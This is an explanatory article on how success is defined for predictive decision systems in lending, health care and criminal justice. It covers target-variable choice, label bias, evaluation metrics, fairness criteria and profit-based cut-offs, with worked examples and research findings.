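# Choosing success criteria for algorithmic systems: profit, accuracy and fairness

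## How success is defined for a deployed model

Banks, courts, employers and websites use algorithmic systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail, who gets a job interview and which post appears first in a feed. Most of these systems contain a statistical model that learns from past cases to predict something about new ones, and the organisation acts on the prediction. Whether the system counts as a success depends on the standard somebody chose. The standard may be profit, accuracy (the share of predictions that turn out right) or fairness between groups, and a system that does well by one standard can do badly by another.

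The problem is older than machine learning. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) recounts that psychometricians were already studying in the 1960s whether tests that predict performance at school or work are fair to different groups. US lenders have worked under anti-discrimination law for about fifty years and have used scoring models for most of that time. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about this work with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, and describes fair lending as probably the longest-running case of algorithmic fairness in practice.

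The standard of success for a deployed model comes from a series of choices. The organisation starts with a goal, which its staff translate into a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Engineers pick a training loss, the number that training minimises. Someone sets a cut-off, the score above which the decision applies to a person. The team compares candidate models on a test measure, and after launch managers track a business measure such as profit. "Objective function" is the general name for the quantity that a system's builders want it to maximise or minimise. In the narrow technical sense, it means the training loss, but the other choices affect what the system does just as much.

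### From a goal to a target variable

A bank's goal may simply be profit. A criminal justice agency may want to jail fewer people before trial and also keep the public safe. These goals can conflict, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that more data will not resolve the conflict. Good test results also cannot justify a goal that the people affected reject, which is why the data scientist Cathy O'Neil emphasizes who gets to define success.

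People who choose a goal for a model also decide, almost without noticing, whom to assess and which actions to consider. A lender's model scores only the people who apply, so a lender that discourages some people from applying can still look fair on every measure it computes afterwards. Most models allow only two outcomes, granting or refusing the loan, although the lender could also offer a longer term at a lower interest rate.

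The next step is to choose the target variable. A bank has no direct record of creditworthiness, so it has to predict something its records do cover, such as the probability of a missed payment. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses this example to illustrate "problem formulation", the work of turning a real-world problem into a prediction task.

The target a model predicts can end up far from the business goal it is meant to serve. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a project that one of them observed during six months inside the data science team of a large US company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who needed finance and had poor or limited credit histories, and it wanted to improve the quality of these leads. The business team agreed that a good lead was one that a particular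 dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their approval decisions, so there was little data to train a model on. The team turned to credit scores, which it held for about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team defined a good lead as one with a score above 500. Many leads fell in the range from 476 to 525, which includes scores on both sides of that threshold, and for these the data scientist's best models did slightly better than a coin toss. The company halted the project.

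CarCorp's goal changed without anyone intending it, through a series of sensible responses to missing data. By the end, a business analyst was explaining the failure as a difficulty in telling low credit scores apart, and the explanation no longer mentioned the dealers.

The target variable limits what every later measurement can detect, because test data usually have the same kind of labels as training data. Passi and Barocas give the example of using arrests to stand in for crime. A model can predict arrests very well, and if police arrest some groups more readily than others, the test results will not show this.

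### The lending example

A hypothetical lender receives applications from 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. The target variable is repayment, and the model gives each applicant one of three scores. The score is the applicant's true chance of repaying, so 75 of every 100 people with a score of 0.75 repay.

| Score | Applicants in A | Repayers in A | Applicants in B | Repayers in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
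| 0.9 | 600 | 540 | 300 | 270 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 225 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 300 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 805 | 1,000 | 690 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. It is 80.5% in group A and 69% in group B. The example gives no reason for the difference, which could come from unequal incomes or from a history of discrimination that left group B with less to fall back on. The cause doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it may affect what one thinks the lender should do about the gap.

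### The training loss and the cut-off

Engineers rarely train a model on accuracy itself. Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips between right and wrong, so it gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) notes that practitioners use smooth substitutes instead, chiefly squared error and log loss. Squared error is the square of the gap between the score and the outcome, where repayment counts as 1 and default as 0. An applicant with a score of 0.9 who repays adds 0.01 to the total, and one who defaults adds 0.81. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. For the same two applicants, log loss is 0.11 and 2.30, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

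Averaged over many cases, both losses are lowest when the score equals the true chance of the outcome. This matters when choosing a cut-off, because a cut-off of 0.8 means "at least an 80% chance of repayment" only if the scores behave like probabilities. A model trained with a different loss could rank applicants sensibly but produce scores that can't be read as probabilities.

If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.8, only applicants with a score of 0.9 get loans. This threshold follows from how much the lender loses on a default and earns on a repaid loan. Each applicant then falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. The first four rows below show the cells for each group, and the remaining rows show the rates calculated from them.

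| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (approved, repay) | 540 | 270 |
| False positives (approved, default) | 60 | 30 |
| False negatives (refused, would have repaid) | 265 | 420 |
| True negatives (refused, would have defaulted) | 135 | 280 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 67.1% | 39.1% |
| False positive rate | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 90% |
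| Accuracy | 67.5% | 55% |

The rates are easy to confuse, and Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani advise looking at the denominators in *Bias and Fairness*. The true positive rate is the share of repayers whom the rule selects (540 of 805 in A, 270 of 690 in B). The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the rule selects (60 of 195 in A, 30 of 310 in B). The positive predictive value is the share of selected people who repay (540 of 600 in A, 270 of 300 in B).

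The true positive rates differ, even though the scores are sound and both groups face the same cut-off, because more of B's repayers have lower scores. Only 270 of B's 690 repayers have a score of 0.9, compared with 540 of A's 805.

A real lender could not complete this table, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this problem as selective labels. In the example, the lender would see that 810 of its 900 loans were repaid, but not that 685 of the applicants it refused would also have repaid. It can therefore calculate the approval rates and the positive predictive value from its own records, but the true and false positive rates depend on a guess about the people it turned away. Some analysts extend the model's predictions to them. Others assume that past refusals were all correct, which Mitchell and colleagues think is unlikely. Readers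 need to know which guess a lender's reported true positive rate relies on.

The meaning of "positive" varies between studies. Here it means repayment, so a positive prediction helps the applicant. In the criminal justice studies it means reoffending, and a positive prediction can keep someone in jail. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Procaccia and de Raaij, 2026) reproduces the best-known figures, which come from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of African Americans and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. These are false positive rates, and the errors do more harm to the group with the higher rate. In the lending example, group A has the higher false positive rate, which means its defaulters get loans more easily. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest,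 as a rule of thumb, looking at false positives when the decision punishes people and at false negatives when it helps them. Even within lending, some studies treat default as the positive outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

### Test measures

Before launch, the team compares candidate models on past cases that it kept out of training. Accuracy is the obvious measure, but it can mislead. At a cut-off of 0.8, the lender in the example makes the right decision for 1,225 of its 2,000 applicants, or 61.25%. If it lent to everybody, it would be right 74.75% of the time but would fund 505 defaulters instead of 90. Accuracy gives equal weight to refusing a repayer and funding a defaulter. Flores and colleagues prove that ranking decision rules by accuracy is the same as ranking them by cost when both kinds of error are assumed to cost the same. Few lenders, doctors or judges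 would knowingly accept that assumption.

Other measures apply to the scores themselves and need no cut-off.

- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The lending example gives 0.747.
- **The KS statistic**, after Kolmogorov and Smirnov, is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who lie at or below it. In the example the gap is widest at 0.4, where it is 47.5% minus 10.7%, or about 0.37.
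- **The Brier score** is the mean squared error on the test cases, so lower is better. The example gives 0.154. A model that gave everyone the overall base rate would get 0.189.

AUC and KS depend only on the order of the scores. If a programming error halved every score, both would stay the same, even though a lender with a cut-off of 0.8 would refuse every applicant. The Brier score would get worse and so reveal the fault.

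Flores and colleagues work out which error costs each measure implies. The Brier score averages the losses from bad decisions, giving equal weight to every possible ratio between the costs of the two types of error. Log loss gives more weight to the extreme ratios. AUC is also an average, but its weights depend on the model's own scores, so changing the model also changes how much each error counts. Flores and colleagues favour the Brier score and log loss when each decision is independent of the others and the costs are uncertain. Medical statisticians had objected that the Brier score averages over cost ratios no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues largely accept this objection and propose a version that averages only over a plausible range.

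Flores and colleagues used a language model to record how researchers evaluated their classifiers in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at the general machine learning conference and the fairness conference, where more than half of the papers used it. AUC was the most common at the health conference. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used log loss. Many researchers thus train models on one measure and choose among them using another, which makes different assumptions about how much each kind of error matters.

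Lenders do not agree on a measure either. Black and colleagues found that some fair lending teams judge performance by AUC, and others by KS, accuracy or a forecast of dollars lost. The choice matters because it determines which models a firm will consider. One interviewee described modellers who had a model with a KS of 0.5 and would not look at an alternative with 0.49. Another had heard the argument that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. A difference that small seems unlikely to matter to the business, and a firm that measured performance in dollars would at least have to estimate how much the difference was worth.

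### The business measure after launch

Once a model is in use, companies judge it by the money it makes rather than by the measure used in testing. Lenders often use the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform, using estimates of race and gender based on borrowers' names. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, and loans to Black borrowers 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. This is the opposite of what the platform's pricing policy would suggest, because the platform wanted higher returns from riskier borrowers, and Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups.

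The likely cause lies earlier in the process. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same inputs. It underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women, which would make loans too cheap for Black borrowers and too expensive for women. They then built a second model that also used race and gender, which US law does not allow lenders to do. The errors by group disappeared, but the AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. A team that compared the models on AUC alone would have seen almost no difference, although the first misjudged the risk of whole groups of customers.

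Profit is also an incomplete measure, because it exists only for loans that the lender made. Coots and colleagues concede that a lender could turn away minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest, and show no gap in returns.

After launch, firms also keep tracking the measure they used in testing, because a model gets worse as the population changes. An interviewee told Black and colleagues that some lenders let performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain, and asked why the same firms refuse a loss of that size when it would narrow a gap between groups. If a firm considers a 2.5% loss from drift too small to act on, it needs a reason other than its size to call the same loss from a fairer model prohibitive.

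### Fairness measures

The fairness measures reuse the rates in the table and compare them across groups. Each answers to a different complaint.

Members of group B might first point out that they get half as many loans as group A, 300 against 600. They are asking for demographic parity, which means equal selection rates across groups. Lenders often report the comparison as an adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by the other's. Here the ratio is 0.5, well under the 0.8 used as a rule of thumb in US law.

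Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Procaccia and de Raaij give an extreme case of a rule that gets every decision right in one group and every decision wrong in the other, yet selects half of each. Second, demographic parity can forbid a perfect prediction. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would approve 80.5% of group A and 69% of group B, which would violate demographic parity.

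These objections rely on the assumption that the recorded outcomes are accurate. Mitchell and colleagues mention immigrant communities that have tended to borrow informally rather than from banks, so official records understate how reliably their members repay. If group B's records contain that kind of error, it affects every measure that uses repayment but not a comparison of selection rates.

Members of B who would have repaid have a more specific complaint, because the lender refuses 61% of them but only 33% of such people in A. Hardt and colleagues introduced the criterion of equal opportunity, which requires true positive rates to be equal across groups. Their idea was that people who pay back their loans should have had the same chance of getting one. The criterion doesn't restrict how the lender treats those who default.

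Equalized odds requires both the true positive rates and the false positive rates to be equal across groups. The lender in the example also favours A in its false positives, giving loans to 30.8% of defaulters in A and 9.7% in B. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues count that as an advantage over demographic parity, since a lender can move towards equalized odds by predicting better.

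Another complaint is that a score can misstate one group's risk. If women with a score of 0.75 in fact repaid 80% of the time, the lender would be treating them as worse risks than they are and charging them accordingly. Calibration within groups rules this out by requiring a given score to correspond to the same chance of the outcome in every group. The lending example was constructed to meet this requirement, but the model that Coots and colleagues rebuilt violates it.

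Mitchell and colleagues observe that equal opportunity and equalized odds reflect the perspective of the people being judged, because they compare people whose later behavior is the same. Calibration is closer to the perspective of the lender, who knows the score but not the outcome when deciding. Both perspectives are reasonable, but an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both when base rates differ between groups.

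Another fairness criterion requires equal positive predictive value, which means that approved applicants in every group repay at the same rate. These rates can differ even when the lender applies the same standard to everyone, so a higher repayment rate among B's borrowers would not show that B was held to a higher standard. In the example, the value is 90% in both groups only because all the approved applicants have the same score. If the lender lowers the cut-off to 0.7, so that applicants with a score of 0.75 also get loans, the value becomes 85% in A and 81.4% in B, even though the standard is the same for both groups and the scores are still exactly right. The averages differ because a larger share of B's borrowers are now just above the cut-off. Coots and colleagues call this the problem of inframarginality, and it is why they compared returns on loans rather than default rates.

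## Choosing what the model predicts

Like the bank with no direct record of creditworthiness, an employer that wants good salespeople has no direct record of who is good. In an example from Passi and Barocas, the employer might use sales figures as a substitute, because it has records of those. Even default, the outcome lenders most want to predict, needs a definition. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) points out that a lender has to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default.

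Every later accuracy figure measures only how well the model predicts the recorded outcome, so it can miss errors in the records. In the lending example, suppose a debt collector in group B's neighbourhoods posts payments late, and the lender's records therefore list one in five of B's repaid loans as defaults. In B, 300 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, but only 72% of them would be recorded as repaying. A model that can tell the groups apart, perhaps from postcodes, learns to give these applicants a score of 0.72, and at a cut-off of 0.8 the lender refuses everyone in group B. Test data from the same records would show 216 of the 300 repaying, which matches the score. The model would therefore pass a test of calibration within groups even though it underestimates every group B applicant's chance of repaying.

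Researchers call this problem label bias. The label is the recorded outcome for each case, and it is biased when it differs systematically from the real outcome.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

The best-documented case comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. Outside researchers seldom see how a commercial product works, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target variable. The algorithm was built to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and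 its inputs did not include race.

The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The program automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

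The algorithm was well calibrated on costs. Black patients in the top 5% of scores later cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059, and the two groups were also close at the median score. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so cost was a misleading measure of illness. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations, including transport, the demands of jobs and child care, and distrust of the health system. They also cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. A more accurate cost model would only have reproduced the differences in spending more closely.

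To see how much the target mattered, the team trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table shows what share of each outcome the patients in each model's top 3% accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
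|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, while no other column changes by as much as five points. A manager could have defended any of the three targets. Predicting chronic conditions finds more illness and almost the same share of avoidable costs, so fairness conflicted here with finding expensive patients but not with finding sick ones.

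The paper's abstract reports a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, based on a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at that threshold were equally ill. The simulation uses how ill each patient turned out to be, which is not known when a model makes its predictions. The 46.5% therefore describes the size of the disparity, and the 26.7% is a better guide to what changing the target can achieve.

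Doctors had a say in who joined the program, but they corrected for the scores only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% that would have resulted from picking at random among people with similar scores. Enrolling the same number of people by predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The team then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together, the team and the manufacturer tried a new target that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new model was a prototype, and in 2019 the manufacturer was still only planning to release an improved version.

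### The response from regulators and vendors

New York's financial and health departments wrote to the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealth Group the day after the study came out. They told the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or to stop using it, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review. The study had not named the product, but the regulators' letter, quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, identifies it as Impact Pro. A demand for proof has little force unless it specifies the outcome to test, because the study's own figures would have looked reassuring if the regulators had accepted costs as the measure.

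Another vendor, the actuarial firm Milliman (2020), tested its MARA risk scores for racial bias with measures similar to those in the study. Milliman left patients' past costs out of MARA's inputs so that people who receive a lot of treatment because their care is poor would not look sicker than they are. Removing cost from the inputs can also help, but it is not the same as removing it from the target.

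### Why teams choose convenient targets

Cost was a normal choice in the industry. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Insurers already hold good cost data, and care management programs exist partly to save money. But the programs save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost was therefore a questionable target even for a health system whose only goal was to save money.

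CarCorp, a car finance business, also chose its target for convenience. It set out to find good leads and ended up trying to predict whether people's credit scores were above 500. Passi and Barocas trace this to practical obstacles. Dealers had little incentive to share their approval decisions. CarCorp could not legally obtain exact credit scores without each person's consent. The data scientist could not tell whether a commercial dataset would help until the company bought it.

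The staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of either target, but the choice would have affected the people looking for loans. Under the original plan, CarCorp would have matched each person with the dealer most likely to finance them, which would have given nearly everyone some chance but repeated any bias in the dealers' past decisions. With credit scores as the target, people below 500 might never have reached a dealer, but dealers might have considered some people above 500 whom they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer, and more data about dealers probably would not have settled the question.

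### Combining several targets

An organisation with several defensible targets can combine them. In Allegheny County, an assessment tool that prioritises homeless people for housing adds together three predictions: whether a person will need inpatient mental health care, go to jail, or visit an emergency room at least four times in the next year. Someone has to decide how much each prediction counts. Watson-Daniels and colleagues measure how far this choice changes who gets help, and call the effect multi-target multiplicity.

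The method trains a separate model for each target, puts the predictions on a common scale and takes a weighted average. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so a weight of 1 on a single target gives the ordinary one-target model. The program's places go to the people with the highest averages. For each person, an optimisation procedure searches for the weights that give the best and worst possible rank. If the person gets a place under one set of weights but not another, the decision depends on a choice that reasonable people could make differently. A second search finds the weights that select the most or fewest members of a given group.

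Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied this to an artificial version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. The mix that selected the most Black patients put 95% of the weight on chronic conditions, 5% on total costs and nothing on avoidable costs. That is so close to predicting chronic conditions alone that mixing probably added little. Mixing can add more when the targets favour different patients. In another test, the researchers created data in which one target favoured younger patients, another favoured older ones, and most members of the disadvantaged group were middle-aged. Averaging the two predictions selected more of that group than using either one alone.

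Changing the weights could also change whether a patient was selected, in nearly 5% of cases. When the researchers kept a single target and switched between models that predicted it almost equally well, the highest figure was a little over 2%. A patient who loses a place because of the weights could reasonably ask why the hospital chose them. When the program had room for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected would have got in under any weights. Those decisions are easier to defend, but all three targets come from the same hospital's records, and a patient whose illness never reached those records would rank low on every one.

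### When more inputs make predictions worse

An organisation that cannot change a biased target can still choose the model's inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that it can backfire to follow the usual advice of supplying every available input and letting training ignore the useless ones.

Suppose, for example, that the lender with faulty records trains two models. One uses only the information behind the original three scores, and the other also uses postcodes, which reveal each applicant's group. The model without postcodes blends the faulty records with the sound ones and gives the best applicants in both groups a score of 0.84. The model with postcodes gives the best applicants 0.9 in group A and 0.72 in group B.

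| | Without postcodes | With postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score against the records | 0.183 | 0.178 |
| Brier score against actual repayment | 0.159 | 0.164 |
| Approved in A at a cut-off of 0.8 | 600 | 600 |
| Approved in B at a cut-off of 0.8 | 300 | 0 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so the model with postcodes predicts the records better but actual repayment worse. The lender sees only the first row, so it would choose the wrong model.

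Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their result uses the covariance between the richer model's predictions and the true outcome among people who look identical to the simpler model. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The richer model's extra squared error on the true outcome equals its improvement on the recorded outcome minus twice the average of this covariance. In the lending example, postcodes carry no information about actual repayment among people with the same original score, so the covariance is zero and the richer model's squared error on actual repayment rises by exactly as much as its squared error on the records falls. A negative covariance makes the rise larger, and a sufficiently positive one turns it into a fall. The usual advice does hold when errors in the records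 are random noise, unrelated to anything else about the person.

The same effect appeared in the released hospital data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs, one with 150 inputs and one with 128. The smaller set described patients' current health and left out their past spending, age, sex and race. At every program size the researchers tried, the simpler model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. A hospital that had to use cost as its target could therefore have chosen patients better by dropping the other 22 inputs.

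### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Because the hospital also had records of illness, researchers could show that cost was a poor target. Courts have no equivalent record of who commits crimes. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether the person will commit another crime, but the data record only whether police arrest the person again. Arrests depend partly on where the police are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that because police were concentrated in certain areas, they arrested Black people at higher rates than white people who were doing the same thing.

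Two defendants may have the same number of past arrests even though only one lives in a heavily policed district. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that defendant's record probably reflects fewer crimes. If the district itself has little influence on behavior, this defendant is less likely than the other to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests that uses the district as an input will then raise this defendant's risk score when it should lower it.

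Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined this with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on those plus whether the arrest took place in a high-policing area. To compare the models on actual crime, they had to simulate it, using a range of assumptions about how area relates to future offending among people of the same age and arrest record. The model without area had the higher AUC when they assumed that people in high-policing areas offended less, but the model with area had the higher AUC when they assumed that such people offended sufficiently more.

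The arrest data cannot show which assumption is right. A simulation of this kind at least requires a court's advisers to state what they believe about policing, and it shows whether their choice of inputs depends on that belief. It cannot measure how well the court's risk scores predict crime. Using convictions as the target would leave the same problem, since they also record only offences the authorities know about.

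### Testing a target

The most informative test, used by Obermeyer and colleagues, compares groups of people with the same score on a measure of the goal other than the one the model predicted. Tests on the whole population can miss the problem because cost and illness are strongly correlated overall. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity evaluation as a reliable and well-measured variable.

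Where the true outcome is expensive to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a sample of people. Even a sample too small to train a model on may be large enough to show which inputs help. Small samples may also help in choosing between targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports a trial of a method called AEquity on 1,024 patients from the health cost data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. The method could pick out the least biased of the three targets. However, the data already included chronic conditions. A team with only cost data would have had no better target for the method to find.

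The measure used for comparison may itself be biased. A chronic condition enters a hospital's records only after someone diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may be sicker than their records show. If so, the true gap in illness at equal scores was probably wider than 26.3%. Blood test results depend less on a doctor's judgment, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

Even a perfect measure of need would not show a hospital which patients gain the most from care management. Health systems assume that the sickest do, but Obermeyer and colleagues describe this as an assumption rather than a finding. A model could identify the sickest patients correctly and still fill the program with people the nurses can do little to help. To find out who benefits, a hospital would have to compare similar patients inside and outside the program, ideally after assigning places at random.

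## Setting the decision cut-off: profit against accuracy

A lender with a sound target variable and accurate scores still has to decide how high a score an applicant needs. That depends on how much the lender earns when a borrower repays and how much it loses when one defaults.

Call the gain on a repaid loan g and the loss on a default L. If an applicant has probability p of repaying, the lender expects to earn pg − (1 − p)L from the loan, and nothing if it refuses. Lending is worthwhile when the expected amount is above zero, which rearranges to:

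p > L / (L + g)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to estimate the probability of each outcome and then choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. The formula includes neither the base rate nor the applicant's group.

In the lending example, a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 4, so the cut-off is 4/5, or 0.8. An applicant with a score of 0.9 earns the lender 0.5 units on average, while one with 0.75 loses it 0.25 and one with 0.4 loses it 2. The lender therefore approves only the 900 applicants with the top score and earns 450. Any other set of approvals, including one chosen for fairness, would earn less.

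A lender that wanted to be right as often as possible would instead approve everyone who is more likely to repay than to default, which means a cut-off of 0.5.

| Rule | Loans | Repaid | Defaults | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.8 | 900 | 810 | 90 | 61.25% | 450 |
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 1,600 | 1,335 | 265 | 78.75% | 275 |
| Lend to everyone | 2,000 | 1,495 | 505 | 74.75% | −525 |

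Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.5 approves the 700 applicants with a score of 0.75. Of these, 525 repay and 175 default, so the lender makes 350 more correct decisions but earns 175 units less profit.

Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, which matches the formula only when L and g are equal. If defaults cost 1 unit instead of 4, the cut-off of 0.5 would earn 1,070 and that of 0.8 only 720. A team can report accuracy without stating that it assumes L and g are equal, so it can easily make this assumption by accident.

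### Estimating the costs

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a simple model in which a bank earns the interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole loan on a default. If total interest is a fraction z of the loan, the cut-off is 1/(1 + z). Interest of 25% gives 0.8, as in the lending example, and interest of 10% gives 0.91. Most lenders recover something after a default, which lowers the cut-off. If a bank charged 25% and recovered half of each defaulted loan, its cut-off would be 0.67, low enough to approve the 700 applicants with a score of 0.75.

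Other lending costs are harder to estimate. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) assumes that a lender who refuses one applicant lends the money to another, so the cost of a wrong refusal also depends on whether the next customer repays the loan.

Researchers often use a round number for the cost of a default relative to the gain from a repaid loan. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* assumes that it takes four repaid loans to make up for one default, and reports that its results hold with other numbers. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, uses a German credit dataset in which accepting a bad risk costs five times as much as refusing a good one, which implies a cut-off of 0.83. In the lending example, raising the ratio from four to five would change no decisions, but any ratio below three would bring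 in 700 more borrowers. A lender that is unsure of its costs can at least check how many decisions depend on them.

If the scores can't be treated as probabilities, the lender can test many cut-offs on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) calls this method thresholding. Flores and colleagues note that choosing the best cut-off for a badly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it.

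### A fixed number of places

So far, each decision has been independent of the others. But a lender with money for only 450 loans, or a hospital with limited places in a care program, has to rank people and select from the top until the money or places run out. As long as the last person selected is still worth selecting, only the order of the scores matters.

When the number of places, k, is known in advance, a suitable measure is precision among the top k, the share of those selected who have the outcome. Replacing a defaulter with a repayer raises profit by g + L, so the model with the most repayers in its top k is also the most profitable, whatever the values of g and L. When k is uncertain, Flores and colleagues match the problem to AUC, which averages over many possible values of k.

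That average can lead a particular organisation to choose the wrong model. *The Financing of Debt Relief* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) studies US mortgage companies that can buy delinquent loans back from investors, which requires cash and can lead to easier terms for the borrower. It compares two hypothetical scores for a population in which half of borrowers would recover with help. Score A identifies 20% of borrowers as certain to recover and gives the rest a 37.5% chance. Score B gives half of borrowers an 80% chance and the other half a 20% chance. Score B has the higher AUC, 0.80 against 0.70.

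The better choice between A and B depends on how many loans the company can afford to buy back. In June 2020, non-bank companies bought back 7.2% of eligible loans. At that level A is worth two-thirds more than B, because every borrower it selects recovers. Banks bought back 86.2%, and at that level B is worth 2.4 times as much as A, because the task is then to avoid the borrowers least likely to recover. AUC averages value over all funding levels from zero to 100%, and neither kind of company was operating at the average level.

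Precision can also mislead when k changes. In the lending example, cutting the number of loans from 1,600 to 900 raises the share repaid from 83.4% to 90%, with no change to the model. A lender that runs short of money may therefore report better results simply because it is lending to fewer people.

### Choosing models by profit

A lender that knows its costs can compare models by the profit each would earn at the right cut-off. Medical statisticians use an equivalent measure called net benefit. They multiply the number of false positives by the odds at the cut-off, subtract the result from the number of true positives, and divide by the number of people. In the lending example, the cut-off of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so net benefit is (810 − 4 × 90)/2,000, or 0.225, which is the profit per applicant.

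Lenders rarely know in advance how much they will lose on a default. Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues (2014) therefore calculate an expected maximum profit in *Development and application of consumer credit scoring models using profit-based classification measures*. They measure profit against a baseline of lending to everyone, so refusing a defaulter saves the part of the loan that would have been lost, and refusing a repayer gives up the return on the loan. In their data, many defaulters eventually paid everything back, a smaller number paid nothing, and the rest were spread roughly evenly in between. For each possible loss, they find the most profitable cut-off, then average the resulting profits, weighted by how likely each loss is. The calculation also gives the share of applicants to refuse.

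Models with the same AUC can differ widely in expected maximum profit. Verbraken and colleagues constructed four models that all had an AUC of 0.65, and the best had more than twice the expected maximum profit of the worst. AUC covers the whole range of cut-offs, including some at which a lender would refuse far too many good customers.

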